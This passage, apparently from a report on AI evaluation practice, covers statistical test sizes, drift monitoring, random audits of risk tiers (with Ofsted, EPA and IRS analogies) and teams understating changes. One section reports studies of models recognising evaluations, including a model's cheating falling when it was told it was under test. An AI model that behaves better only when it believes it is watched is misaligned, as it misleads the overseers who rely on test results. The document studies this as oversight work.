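Suppose a system fails in a share $f$ of conversations. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-f)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 200 conversations with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The chain's limit was 10 wrong cancellations in 100,000, and showing that the assistant is below it would take about 30,000 trials with no failures. Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed. For example, to show a rate below 1%, testers need 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

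The same arithmetic gives the detection probability $p$ used to calculate the interval. A test of $n$ trials has probability $1-(1-f)^n$ of finding a failure that occurs in a fraction $f$ of conversations. A test of 200 conversations therefore has an 87% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, but only an 18% chance of finding one that occurs in 0.1%.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the rate by the number of requests. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), safety testers who run a model 2,000 times typically see no failures. That puts the rate below 0.15%, which allows up to 1,500 failures a year at a million requests a year. If neither of two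 versions fails in testing, testers also can't tell which one fails less. The paper proposes partly reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the model's word choices until failures are common enough to count, then estimating the real rate from those counts. A company that rents its model probably can't do this, because the method requires more access than most suppliers give.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean run on 520 harmful requests should change a tester's mind. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the odds fall by only 23%.

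### Comparing a new version with the baseline

After a change, testers usually want to know whether the new version fails more often than the baseline. This takes more trials, because chance affects both results. Suppose they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from $f_0$ to $f_1$. If $\bar f$ is the average of the two rates, each version needs about

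$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\bar f\,(1-\bar f)}{(f_1 - f_0)^2}$$

trials. Telling a 3% failure rate from 1% takes about 600 trials per version, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 1,830. Rare failures need far more:

| Failure rate | Clean trials to show the rate is lower | Trials per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 340 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,830 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18,500 |
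| 0.01% | 29,956 | 185,500 |

A company can save trials by measuring the baseline thoroughly once. If testers have run the baseline version many thousands of times and know that it fails 1% of the time, they need only about 300 trials of a new version, instead of 600, to detect a rise to 3%. Published scores are a poor substitute for the company's own baseline, since *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

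Giving both versions the same questions also helps, because differences in difficulty between the questions then cancel out.

### Repeating a test without constant false alarms

A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm seems strict enough until a company runs it every week. If nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

Testing many claims at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent claims, each tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, a single run has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may stop investigating.

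The company could use a stricter threshold, such as a 0.1% risk of a false alarm in each weekly test, which keeps the risk over the year to about 5%. But each test would then need about 2.5 times as many trials to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 3%, that is about 1,500 trials per version.

A confirmation run requires fewer additional trials. After an alarm, testers repeat the test with fresh trials and treat the alarm as real only if the second run also raises one. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, both runs raise one in 0.25% of weeks, which reduces the yearly risk of a confirmed false alarm to 12%. While nothing is wrong, the confirmation runs add only 5% to the number of trials. However, a real failure must also raise an alarm in both runs, so the chance of confirming it in any one week falls from 80% to 64%. A refund tool can stay live during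 the confirmation run, but the pharmacy chain should suspend cancellations until the run is complete.

A sequential test lets testers look at the results as often as they like. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) defines such a test as "anytime-valid" if the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays within a fixed limit, however much data arrives. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that tests with a fixed number of trials lose their guarantee when testers monitor results continuously.

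One kind of sequential test keeps a running score. Suppose the baseline fails 1% of the time, and testers want to detect a rise to 3%. They start with a score of 1. After each trial they multiply it by the probability of the result at a 3% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%. A failure triples the score, and a success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

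$$0.01 \times 3 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.97}{0.99} = 1.$$

The score then does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. Testers who raise the alarm at 20 therefore have at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, whether they check weekly or hourly. If the true rate is 3% from the start, the score takes about 250 trials on average to reach 20.

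This test detects new failures more slowly after a long quiet period. After 1,000 trials at the baseline rate, the score is typically around 0.0001, and it could take more than 900 further trials for a new failure to trigger the alarm. Testers can avoid this by restarting the score with each new version, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With 12 restarts a year, they can keep the total risk under 5% by raising the alarm level from 20 to 240, which increases the average detection time from about 250 trials to about 440.

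When a supplier changes a system without announcing it, testers don't know when to restart the score. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a change-point detection problem, in which testers have to weigh faster alarms against more false ones.

### A method for monitoring rented models

Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues built to detect silent changes, uses a sequential test. Every few hours it sends a model a fixed set of prompts and collects 800 answers of a few tokens each. It converts the answers into lists of numbers and measures how far they lie from the baseline answers. To check whether chance could explain the distance, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often a split produces a distance at least as large. It then adds the result to a running total of evidence, so a small but lasting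 shift can eventually raise an alarm.

Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of deliberate change to models on their own server: the model family, the version, the serving software, the precision of the weights and the temperature. The monitor detected four of them at the next hourly check but took longer to detect the slight change in temperature. Each change raised exactly one alarm.

Results from real suppliers were less consistent. In November 2025, the monitor raised an alarm at nearly every check of the Kimi-K2 model at one supplier, DeepInfra, but at none of the checks at Moonshot, the model's developer. A deployer can't run a short test after every alarm if alarms come every few hours. It would do better to change supplier, or to run its evaluations at many different times to cover the variation.

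After each alarm, Stability Monitor uses the newest answers as its baseline. That is a sensible way to spot the next change, but it doesn't replace comparing the current system with the last fully evaluated version.

### What a short test can detect

A short test can find large changes in common behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how large the changes must be for the test to detect them. The test asked two small open-weight models 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than a task needs, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question came in six wordings. The test also included 35 harmful requests.

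On self-interest, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the right answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could miss a model that started complying with one more harmful request in ten. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

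Adding more wordings of the same question helps less than adding new questions. If answers to the six wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. Using a better AI model to score the answers would also help little, because the scoring model caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

Before relying on a test that compares versions, a company should run it twice on the same version. Kaplan did this 40 times with a test of self-interest, which wrongly reported a difference twice, as expected with a 5% false-positive rate. If a company's test reports false differences much more often than that, its error margins are too small.

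An unchanged total can hide a serious decline in one behaviour, as with the scaffold changes described earlier. In a preliminary run, fine-tuning one model on harmful medical advice made its answers on self-interest about 18 points worse, while its total across seven kinds of behaviour did not change. The company should therefore set a separate pass mark for each claim that matters.

How much to test also depends on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned the model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. The test showed no change in self-interest with reasoning switched on, but the same model gave the right answer 30 points less often with reasoning switched off. A company that lets customers switch reasoning off, or does so itself to save money, has to test the model with reasoning both on and off.

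### Choosing and replacing the items

A good short test contains several kinds of item:

- the worst failures, such as a wrong dose or a cancelled insulin order, even if the baseline has never produced one
- every serious failure that the company has already fixed, in case it returns
- tasks that the baseline completes about half the time, which react most to a change in ability
- ordinary requests that the system should not refuse
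- awkward conditions of use, such as a session that somebody resumes after an hour

The third kind of task is easy to neglect. A loss of ability that lowers the success rate on such a task from 50% to 40% might lower it on an easy task only from 99% to 98.5%, a drop too small for a short test to detect.

Testers should run the most serious items several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt, which raised the agreement to 95%. For estimating an overall failure rate, though, adding new prompts usually helps more than repeating old ones.

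A test loses value as its items leak. Benchmark questions can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, and so can prompts sent to a rented model unless the contract forbids it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues that knowledge of evaluations picked up in training may make a model behave more safely, even if it never mentions being tested. A company's own engineers can also make a test less useful by rewriting the prompt until every item passes, so some items should stay hidden from them.

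To check whether test items have leaked, testers can write new items of the same kind and test both the stored baseline and the current version on the old and new sets. If the baseline scores equally well on both sets but the current version does much better on the old set than on the new one, the old items have probably leaked. Items can also become too easy to show further progress, although a drop in scores would still be informative.

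Replacing about a quarter of the items every three months would renew the test within a year. The items kept each time make the results comparable from one round to the next. Testers should run each new item on the baseline before using it, or they may mistake a harder test for a worse system.

Real conversations are a good source of new test items. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers gave a new model the openings of earlier conversations and had it continue them. This gave better estimates of later misbehaviour than deliberately difficult conversations did. Conversations from public datasets were also useful, so outside evaluators could use the method. It works less well for agents, because testers have to imitate the files and tools the agent would have used. OpenAI also notes that the method covers only risks above a certain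 frequency. A housing association could replay a few hundred repair requests with the names removed, but it would still have to write its own test cases for rare emergencies such as gas leaks.

### Effort matters as much as the number of trials

Some tests measure how often a system does something, and others check whether it can do it at all. One success is enough to show that a system has an ability, while thousands of low-effort attempts may prove little. In the AISI hacking experiments described earlier, no number of trials at the lower token limit would have shown what the models could do at the higher one.

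Kaur shows how to weigh effort against numbers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the system is dangerous, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds if the system is acceptably safe. A failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose a skilled team would succeed against a dangerous system 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is dangerous by nine. If ordinary prompts succeed 0.1% of the time against a dangerous system and 0.05% against a safe one, it would take about 4,400 failures to lower the odds as much. These figures are illustrative. No company knows exactly how often its testers would succeed against a dangerous system ($q_1$), but it can estimate this by planting a known weakness in a copy of the system and seeing how often the testers find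 it.

A high success rate isn't enough. If the team's method works 90% of the time on dangerous systems and 85% on safe ones, a failed attempt divides the odds that the system is dangerous by only 1.5. Testers also have to put the same effort into the baseline as into the new version. If they use a better scaffold or a larger token limit only on the new one, they can't tell whether the system or the testing has improved.

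### What agent evaluations cost

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 in model fees to run one agent on eight benchmarks. Costs vary widely with the model and the task. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), running 300 web tasks cost from $166 with GPT 6.1 Sol to about $800 with Claude Opus 4.7, though the scaffolds also differed. In *Video2World* (2026), where agents build interactive simulations from videos, the two most expensive models cost about $14 per task.

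These prices show what a statistical comparison would cost for each version:

| Tasks | Fees per task | 600 trials (3% against 1%) | 1,830 trials (2% against 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebArena-Pro*, cheapest agent | $0.55 | $330 | $1,000 |
| *WebArena-Pro*, most expensive agent | $2.67 | $1,600 | $4,900 |
| *Video2World*, most expensive models | $14 | $8,400 | $25,600 |

The fees exclude staff time and some of the computing. A company could afford to run the tests in the first row every week, at about $17,000 a year for 600 trials, but the same schedule would cost about $437,000 at the prices in the last row. It makes sense to run cheap conversations after each change and keep most of the long tasks for full evaluations.

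*EarlyEval* (2026) describes another way to shorten test runs. The method predicts from an agent's early steps whether the agent will complete the task, and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced the number of steps while preserving the agents' success rates and ranking. The method is less suitable for safety tests, since an agent may do something harmful only in the last few steps.

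### When the model recognises the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

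Models that recognise an evaluation don't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this pattern, though its author calls the result very tentative. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but hardly affected the previous model.

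Repeating a test reduces random error but not the bias that arises when a model recognises the test. If it recognises the test every time, 3,000 trials without a failure show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time in tests, but its failure rate in real use could be different. Comparing a new version with the baseline can also mislead. Suppose both versions fail 10% of the time in real use and 1% of the time when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises half the tests and the new one recognises 90%, the measured failure rate falls from 5.5% to 1.9%, although customers get no improvement.

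Once a model recognises a test, the company should spend less on repeating that test and more on realistic test items and on checking samples of real use. If the failure rates in tests and in real use differ by more than chance can explain, the company shouldn't use the test result to justify a longer interval between evaluations.

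## Checking low-risk systems at random

A company that rarely tests its low-tier systems will rarely discover that one belongs in a higher tier. The meeting-room assistant that revealed medical appointments could have stayed in the low tier for years, because its low rating delayed the evaluation that would have exposed the mistake. Collecting more test results won't correct the ratings either if nearly all the results come from high-tier systems.

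*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a mathematical model in which a police officer visits one of two districts each day. A computer picks the district at random, weighted by the number of crimes on record in each, and the officer adds a crime to the record whenever a visit uncovers one. Suppose visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in the first district and 11% in the second. In the long run, the computer sends the officer to the second district practically every day. If the two rates are equal, the split of visits depends on the initial records and on luck, and the officer never learns that the districts are alike.

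Crimes that residents report reduce the problem because they enter the record even if no officer visits. A fair split would give the first district 48% of the visits. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 46% if reported and discovered crimes count equally, but only 38% if discovered crimes have 90% of the weight. A company that chooses what to test based on the failures its tests have found has the same problem. Users' complaints help as residents' reports do, but only with failures that users notice.

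### Schools that inspectors left alone

In 2012 the British government exempted English primary and secondary schools with the top grade, "outstanding", from routine inspection to reduce the burden on good schools. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still visit if complaints or performance data raised concerns, or if a school changed significantly. But there was no limit on how long a school could go without inspection if none of these triggers occurred.

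When the exemption ended in November 2020, 43% of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection, according to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022). Another 38% had gone five to ten years. Many had since become academies, which are independent of local authorities. An academy is legally a new school, but government policy let it inherit its predecessor's exemption. An AI company does much the same if it rebuilds an assistant on a new model and keeps the old tier because the product has the same name.

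In the 2021/22 school year, Ofsted graded 371 of these schools, on average more than 13 years after their last inspection. Only 17% remained outstanding, while 62% dropped to "good" and 21% fell to the two lowest grades, "requires improvement" and "inadequate". Ofsted had repeatedly used data to assess the risk at these schools without finding enough reason to inspect them.

These results probably overstate how far exempt schools in general had declined, because Ofsted started with those that had waited longest. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that 30% of exempt schools kept their top grade over the three years to August 2024. But this figure covers only schools that had a graded inspection, and schools with a more recent top grade usually had an ungraded one first.

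Ofsted had also changed the standard. Its 2019 inspection framework made the top grade harder to get, so a school could lose it without getting worse. The share of all outstanding schools that kept the grade then rose from 16% in 2021/22 to 39% in 2023/24. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports several possible reasons besides the order of inspections. Schools may have learned what the new framework required. Inspectors may also have become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a head teacher's death.

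A comparison within one year avoids some of these problems. In ungraded inspections in 2023/24, inspectors doubted the top grade at 38% of the previously exempt schools and 26% of the other outstanding schools. The second group includes nursery and special schools, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests the exemption let some schools decline unnoticed.

The triggers did catch many schools. About 1,900 of the 3,900 schools exempt in 2012 lost the top grade during the exemption, usually after a risk assessment had prompted an inspection. These later figures from Ofsted contradict its *Back into a routine looking at schools in light of COVID* (2021), which called the grade a "one-way valve" that schools almost never lost.

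However, the absence of an alarm was poor evidence that a school was fine. When concerns or major changes led Ofsted to inspect outstanding schools during the exemption, it rated 20% of them below "good". Of the schools graded in 2021/22, which had gone 13 years without setting off an alarm, 21% were rated below "good". The two groups were inspected under different frameworks, so the similar figures may be a coincidence. If Ofsted had also inspected a few exempt schools at random every year, it would have had a fair estimate of the decline long before 2020.

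### Care ratings when inspectors ran short

Old ratings can also accumulate without a formal exemption. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) covers hospitals, family doctors and social care in England. The CQC's inspections fell from 15,757 a year to 6,381 in 2020, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 6,734 by 2023. The average age of a rating rose from 2 years in 2020 to 3 years and 11 months in July 2024.

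The CQC's "outstanding" ratings were on average 4 years and 11 months old, compared with one year for "inadequate" ones. A regulator with too few inspectors should visit bad providers first, but even providers rated "requires improvement" waited an average of nearly a year for the CQC to return, 21% longer than at the end of 2019.

The CQC used to set a maximum time between ratings, based on the last rating. It dropped these limits after a consultation in 2021. The analysis can't show how much this contributed to the backlog, since the number of inspections had already collapsed. But fixed limits would at least have made the backlog obvious, because every inspection past the limit would have counted as overdue.

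Some of the evidence was older than the ratings' dates suggested. Wythenshawe Hospital's overall rating was from 2023, but three of the five ratings behind it were from 2019. A company that retests only what a change affects could similarly overlook how old its other results are. It should count the longest allowed interval between evaluations from the date of its oldest result.

### Tests on known dates

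Frequent tests can still mislead if people know when they will happen. The EPA uses readings from local monitors to decide whether American counties meet the legal limits on airborne particles. To save money, many monitors ran only one day in six, on dates the EPA published before the year began. A county over the limit faces costly restrictions on its factories, so it has a reason to keep the air clean on those dates.

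*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the size of the gap between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when those readings had been far below the limit.

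Hardly anything except the calendar could produce a six-day cycle, and Zou's other comparisons support this explanation. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When a monitor shut down permanently, the gap around it disappeared. Zou also found that local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. That amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can explain only a small part of the gap.

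A newer official study is harder to interpret. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that, from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Zou had found no significant gap at such sites. The report also found a 4% gap at daily monitors, which the public calendar can't explain because they have no scheduled days off. The pollution estimates combined satellite data with the monitors' own readings, so some of the gap could come from the missing readings. Results for the one-day-in-six monitors were inconclusive. The EPA said its own analyses, which it didn't share, didn't support the findings, but it agreed to stop publishing the calendar.

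An AI team that knows its evaluation is on 1 June might delay a risky prompt edit until 2 June, perhaps only to avoid complicating the test. The evaluators would then approve a version that customers use for only one more day. Unannounced dates prevent this. The EPA fixed its dates because technicians have to collect the monitors' filters by hand, and random visits would cost more. For most AI systems, though, software can copy the live prompt, tools and settings on the chosen day, before anyone tells the team. Evaluators can then take several weeks to test the copy.

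A simple method is to test each system on one randomly chosen date per quarter. The next test then comes an average of 1.75 months after a new failure begins, compared with 1.5 months under a fixed quarterly schedule. Two tests can fall almost six months apart, so each period should be at most half the longest interval allowed between tests. After a test early in the quarter, the team will know that no other is due until the next quarter, unless its system can also be picked in a company-wide lottery.

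### A longest interval for every tier

Every tier needs a maximum interval between evaluations, which should also cover systems that the company has exempted from its other rules. This limit should apply even if the cost formula gives a longer interval, because the formula depends on an estimate of harm that may be wrong. In the earlier example, each failure does $1 million of harm a year and the best interval is 30 days. If the company wrongly estimated that harm at $1,000 a year, the formula would give an interval of about two years and seven months.

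Two years seems a reasonable maximum interval between evaluations for low-tier systems, though no study has tested that figure. Few AI products keep the same model, tools and users for longer than that. Systems that change every week will usually need a shorter interval.

A limit on the time between evaluations works only if the company has enough evaluators to meet it. Ofsted has a legal duty to inspect schools at set intervals, and the government gave it extra money to catch up after the pandemic. By August 2025 it had inspected every school open in April 2021, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2025). A company can put similar pressure on itself by reporting overdue evaluations to its board and having software restrict a system whose evaluation is late.

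Random checks can't replace a maximum interval between evaluations. If a company randomly draws 20 of its 200 low-tier systems each year, about 35% of the systems will still be unchecked after ten years. A two-year limit prevents this and requires 100 evaluations a year on its own. Adding the random checks raises that total by only about five, because each one restarts that system's two-year interval.

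### How many systems to draw

Suppose 10 of the 200 low-tier systems belong in a higher tier, and an evaluation always reveals this. If the company checks $n$ systems at random, the chance that it finds at least one of the ten is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{190}{n}}{\binom{200}{n}},$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible draws that contain none of them.

| Systems checked | Wrong ratings found, on average | Chance of finding at least one | Wrong ratings that could remain if the checks find none (95% confidence) |
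|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 41% | up to 50 |
| 20 | 1 | 66% | up to 26 |
| 45 | 2.25 | 93% | up to 11 |
| 100 | 5 | 99.9% | up to 4 |

If an evaluation reveals a wrong rating only half the time, the chance that 20 checks will find one falls from 66% to about 40%. A random check therefore has to be more thorough than an ordinary low-tier evaluation. Evaluators should first rate the system again without seeing its tier, using its actual permissions and a sample of real conversations. They should then test it as thoroughly as they would a medium-tier system.

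Someone outside the product teams should select the systems at random, and no team should be able to postpone its check. A team that had deliberately understated its system's risk tier would have the most reason to ask for a delay.

The company can also draw some extra systems from groups whose records look doubtful. Under its current inspection programme, OSHA may select workplaces with injury rates markedly below their industry's average, as well as those with high rates. According to the National Law Review, OSHA samples low-rate workplaces at random to check that their reports are accurate, and also samples workplaces that sent no report. An AI company could similarly sample systems with far fewer reported incidents than similar products, or with gaps in their change records.

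### Correcting the tiers

Finding one wrong rating can help evaluators find others. Suppose a random check reveals that a low-tier assistant for staff questions can change employees' bank details because it inherited a permission from an older payroll tool. The company moves the assistant to a higher tier, removes the permission if nobody needs it, and then searches all its other systems for the same permission. That search takes hours and may find most of the remaining mistakes of this kind, whereas random checks alone would find only one wrong rating in ten.

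The company can also use the checks to estimate how many ratings are wrong. If 2 of 20 checks find a wrong rating, the estimate for 200 systems is about 20, though the true number could be from about 3 to 60. If several mistakes involve the same criterion, such as permissions, the company should rewrite the definition of that criterion and rate every system on it again.

When the company uses test results to improve its risk score, it has to allow for how it chose the systems. Suppose it evaluates all 20 of its high-tier systems and finds serious failures in six, then evaluates a random 20 of its 200 low-tier systems and finds a serious failure in one. Adding the results gives seven failing systems out of 40, or 17.5%. But each low-tier system in the sample stands for ten, so a better estimate is 6 + 10 = 16 out of 220, or 7.3%, with most of the failing systems in the low tier. This estimate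 is very uncertain because it relies on only one failure in the low-tier sample, but without the random checks the company would have had no estimate for that tier.

The US tax agency, the IRS, keeps its random and targeted audits separate for this reason. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train a score that selects other returns for audit. It doesn't train the score on the audits the score selected.

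### Whether random checks waste effort

Most random checks of low-risk systems will confirm that the system is low-risk, and the testers could have spent that time on a dangerous one. In the simulations by Duflo and colleagues described earlier, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is a good argument against choosing every evaluation at random, but a much weaker one against choosing a small share that way.

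Henderson and colleagues measured what a small share costs. They replayed IRS data from 2006 to 2014 and let different rules choose 600 returns a year, after two years of random choices to start the model:

| Rule for choosing returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
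| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the error by more than half and found about 5% less tax, a loss within the margin of error. The purely targeted rule found the most tax, so random audits didn't pay for themselves in revenue over those nine years. But the targeted rule's model started with two years of random data, and every return in the experiment came from the IRS's random audits. A company that has never checked its risk tiers at random can't expect its targeting to work as well.

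A weighted lottery is a compromise that gives every system some chance of selection and riskier systems a higher chance. In the same experiment, Henderson and colleagues found $41.5 million this way, with an average error of 0.4%. But the individual estimates varied so much between runs that a company with a few dozen checks should probably prefer the simpler method.

Whether a random check is worth its price depends on the share of wrong ratings $m$, the chance $p$ that a check reveals one, the harm $V$ that correcting it would avert and the cost $c$ of the check. The check pays for itself if

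$$mpV > c.$$

If 5% of the ratings are wrong and a $20,000 check always reveals a wrong one, checking a system at random is worth the price only if correcting a rating averts more than $400,000 of harm. Correcting the rating of a chemotherapy assistant in the low tier would easily avert that much, but correcting the rating of a refund tool that should have been in the medium tier might not. This calculation leaves out what the company learns about its other ratings, so it understates the value of the first few checks.

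Reserving a tenth of full evaluations for systems picked by lottery is a sensible starting point. A company should use a larger share, perhaps a fifth, in its first year or after changing its rating method, because it doesn't yet know how many ratings are wrong. The share should also be larger if an error could be lethal or if users would rarely notice a failure. After several rounds without a wrong rating, the company can reduce the share, but not to zero, because new systems and permissions keep creating chances for mistakes.

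The right share to check also depends on the number of systems, because the accuracy of an estimate of how many ratings are wrong depends much more on the number of checks than on the share. If 5% of ratings are wrong, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong rating among 2,000 systems, and almost the same chance among 200. A large company can therefore learn a lot by checking a small percentage of its systems. A company with 15 systems can't learn much from one or two random checks a year, so it should rely mainly on a short maximum interval between evaluations and have someone independent review every rating.

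## How changes and risk tiers are understated

The company that pays for a re-evaluation usually decides whether it is needed. A full evaluation may cost $20,000, as in the earlier example, and can delay a release by a month. The company avoids both the expense and the delay by calling the change minor. If it is wrong, customers and bystanders bear much of the harm, perhaps months later, and may never connect it with the change. Individual employees also have an incentive to call changes minor. Engineers delay their colleagues' work when they call an edit material, and they will probably never hear again about an edit they wrongly called minor.

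### How it is done

A team can split a large change into small ones. Suppose the pharmacy chain's engineers want the assistant to cancel orders. In the first week they let it see the cancellation queue, in the second they let it draft cancellations for staff to approve, and in the third they drop the approval for orders under £50. A reviewer who sees only the third change may take it for a small adjustment to a limit. The whole change is visible if somebody compares each version with the baseline.

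A release's name can also make a change look smaller than it is. "Preview", "experimental" and "version 4.1" describe a company's plans or numbering system, but the risk depends on who can use the model and what it can do for them. An experimental model that 100 million people can use exposes as many people to its risks as a finished model would.

A team can also understate a change by describing the edit but not its effect. "Removed one line from the prompt" is accurate even if that line required the assistant to ask a pharmacist before cancelling insulin. The entry should read "Assistant can now cancel insulin orders without asking a pharmacist", which makes clear that the change is not minor.

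A team can also understate a system's risk tier. It can rate the intended use and ignore what people do with the system, count a clerk who approves 300 suggestions an hour as human control, or rate the system's parts separately. A tool that reads medical records and a tool that sends emails may each look harmless, but an assistant with both can send a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person.

Under-reporting incidents makes every later calculation too optimistic. The cost method sets the interval in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda L}$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $L$ is the yearly harm from each failure. A team that records half its failures, and half the harm from each, reduces $\lambda L$ to a quarter of its true value and so doubles the interval. This can happen without staff hiding anything, for example when a support desk files wrong cancellations under "customer error".

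### Telling mistakes from deliberate understatement

Many wrong classifications are made in good faith. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update to be fairly subtle, and the engineers who redirected Anthropic's server traffic had no reason to think the change was important. Companies can also miss even a serious gap for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes one in an Anthropic classifier, an automatic filter, that lasted eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and retroactively worsened its rating for one class of chemical and biological risk.

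The best evidence of intent is what people knew and what they did when they learned more. Somebody who misjudges a change and later corrects the record has made a mistake, but knowingly leaving the record wrong deceives whoever relies on it, even if the original entry was an honest error.

The direction of the errors also matters, because careless reviewers should sometimes call a trivial change material. Suppose an audit finds 12 wrong classifications, and 11 of them avoided a test. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance that 11 or more of the 12 would avoid a test is about 0.3%. For this comparison, the auditors must check "material" decisions as well as "not material" ones, or they can find errors in only one direction. Even then, a lopsided result shows only that something is pushing decisions one way, which could be optimism about one's own work rather than dishonesty.

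The company's next step depends on whether the understatement came from ignorance or deceit, because training can fix only ignorance. Safeguards have to catch both, since the effect on a patient whose insulin order disappears is the same.

### Rules that leave the decision to the developer

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that rules in the EU, California and New York share the weakness of largely letting the developer decide which changes are material. They give the example of a system that a company uses internally and assesses in January. In February, engineers fine-tune it daily, connect new tools and change how staff work with it. By March its abilities may be very different, but if each change is immaterial under the company's own criteria, none requires a new disclosure. The state eventually receives the quarterly summary, but not the underlying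 test data. Kwon and Casper write that quarterly checks of such systems may only show what each system was like at the time of the check, while it continues to change.

The problem is worse for internal systems, which may have none of the version numbers, release dates or user complaints that reveal changes to a product sold to customers. Engineers can also copy one assessed system into several variants that then develop separately. Kwon and Casper add that the EU Code lets providers define their own risk tiers, so a developer could describe its offices as a low-risk setting that needs weaker safeguards. Yet internal systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to code and data.

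The risk that small changes accumulate without prompting re-evaluation comes more from weak enforcement than from the EU Code's wording. The Code's test is whether the justification still holds, and many small changes can undermine it as thoroughly as one large change, so a provider that judged each step only against the one before would arguably be misreading the rule. The six-month deadline also limits how long changes can accumulate in a provider's most capable models on the market. But no outsider routinely sees the individual decisions, so a misreading could last until the next report, and for a purely internal model there may be no such report.

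Change control plans allow some updates in advance, such as security patches and usability improvements, but *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024) points out that it is unclear how these plans would stop such updates from adding up to a substantial modification. Comparing each update with the baseline version would limit the total change.

### Boeing's flight software

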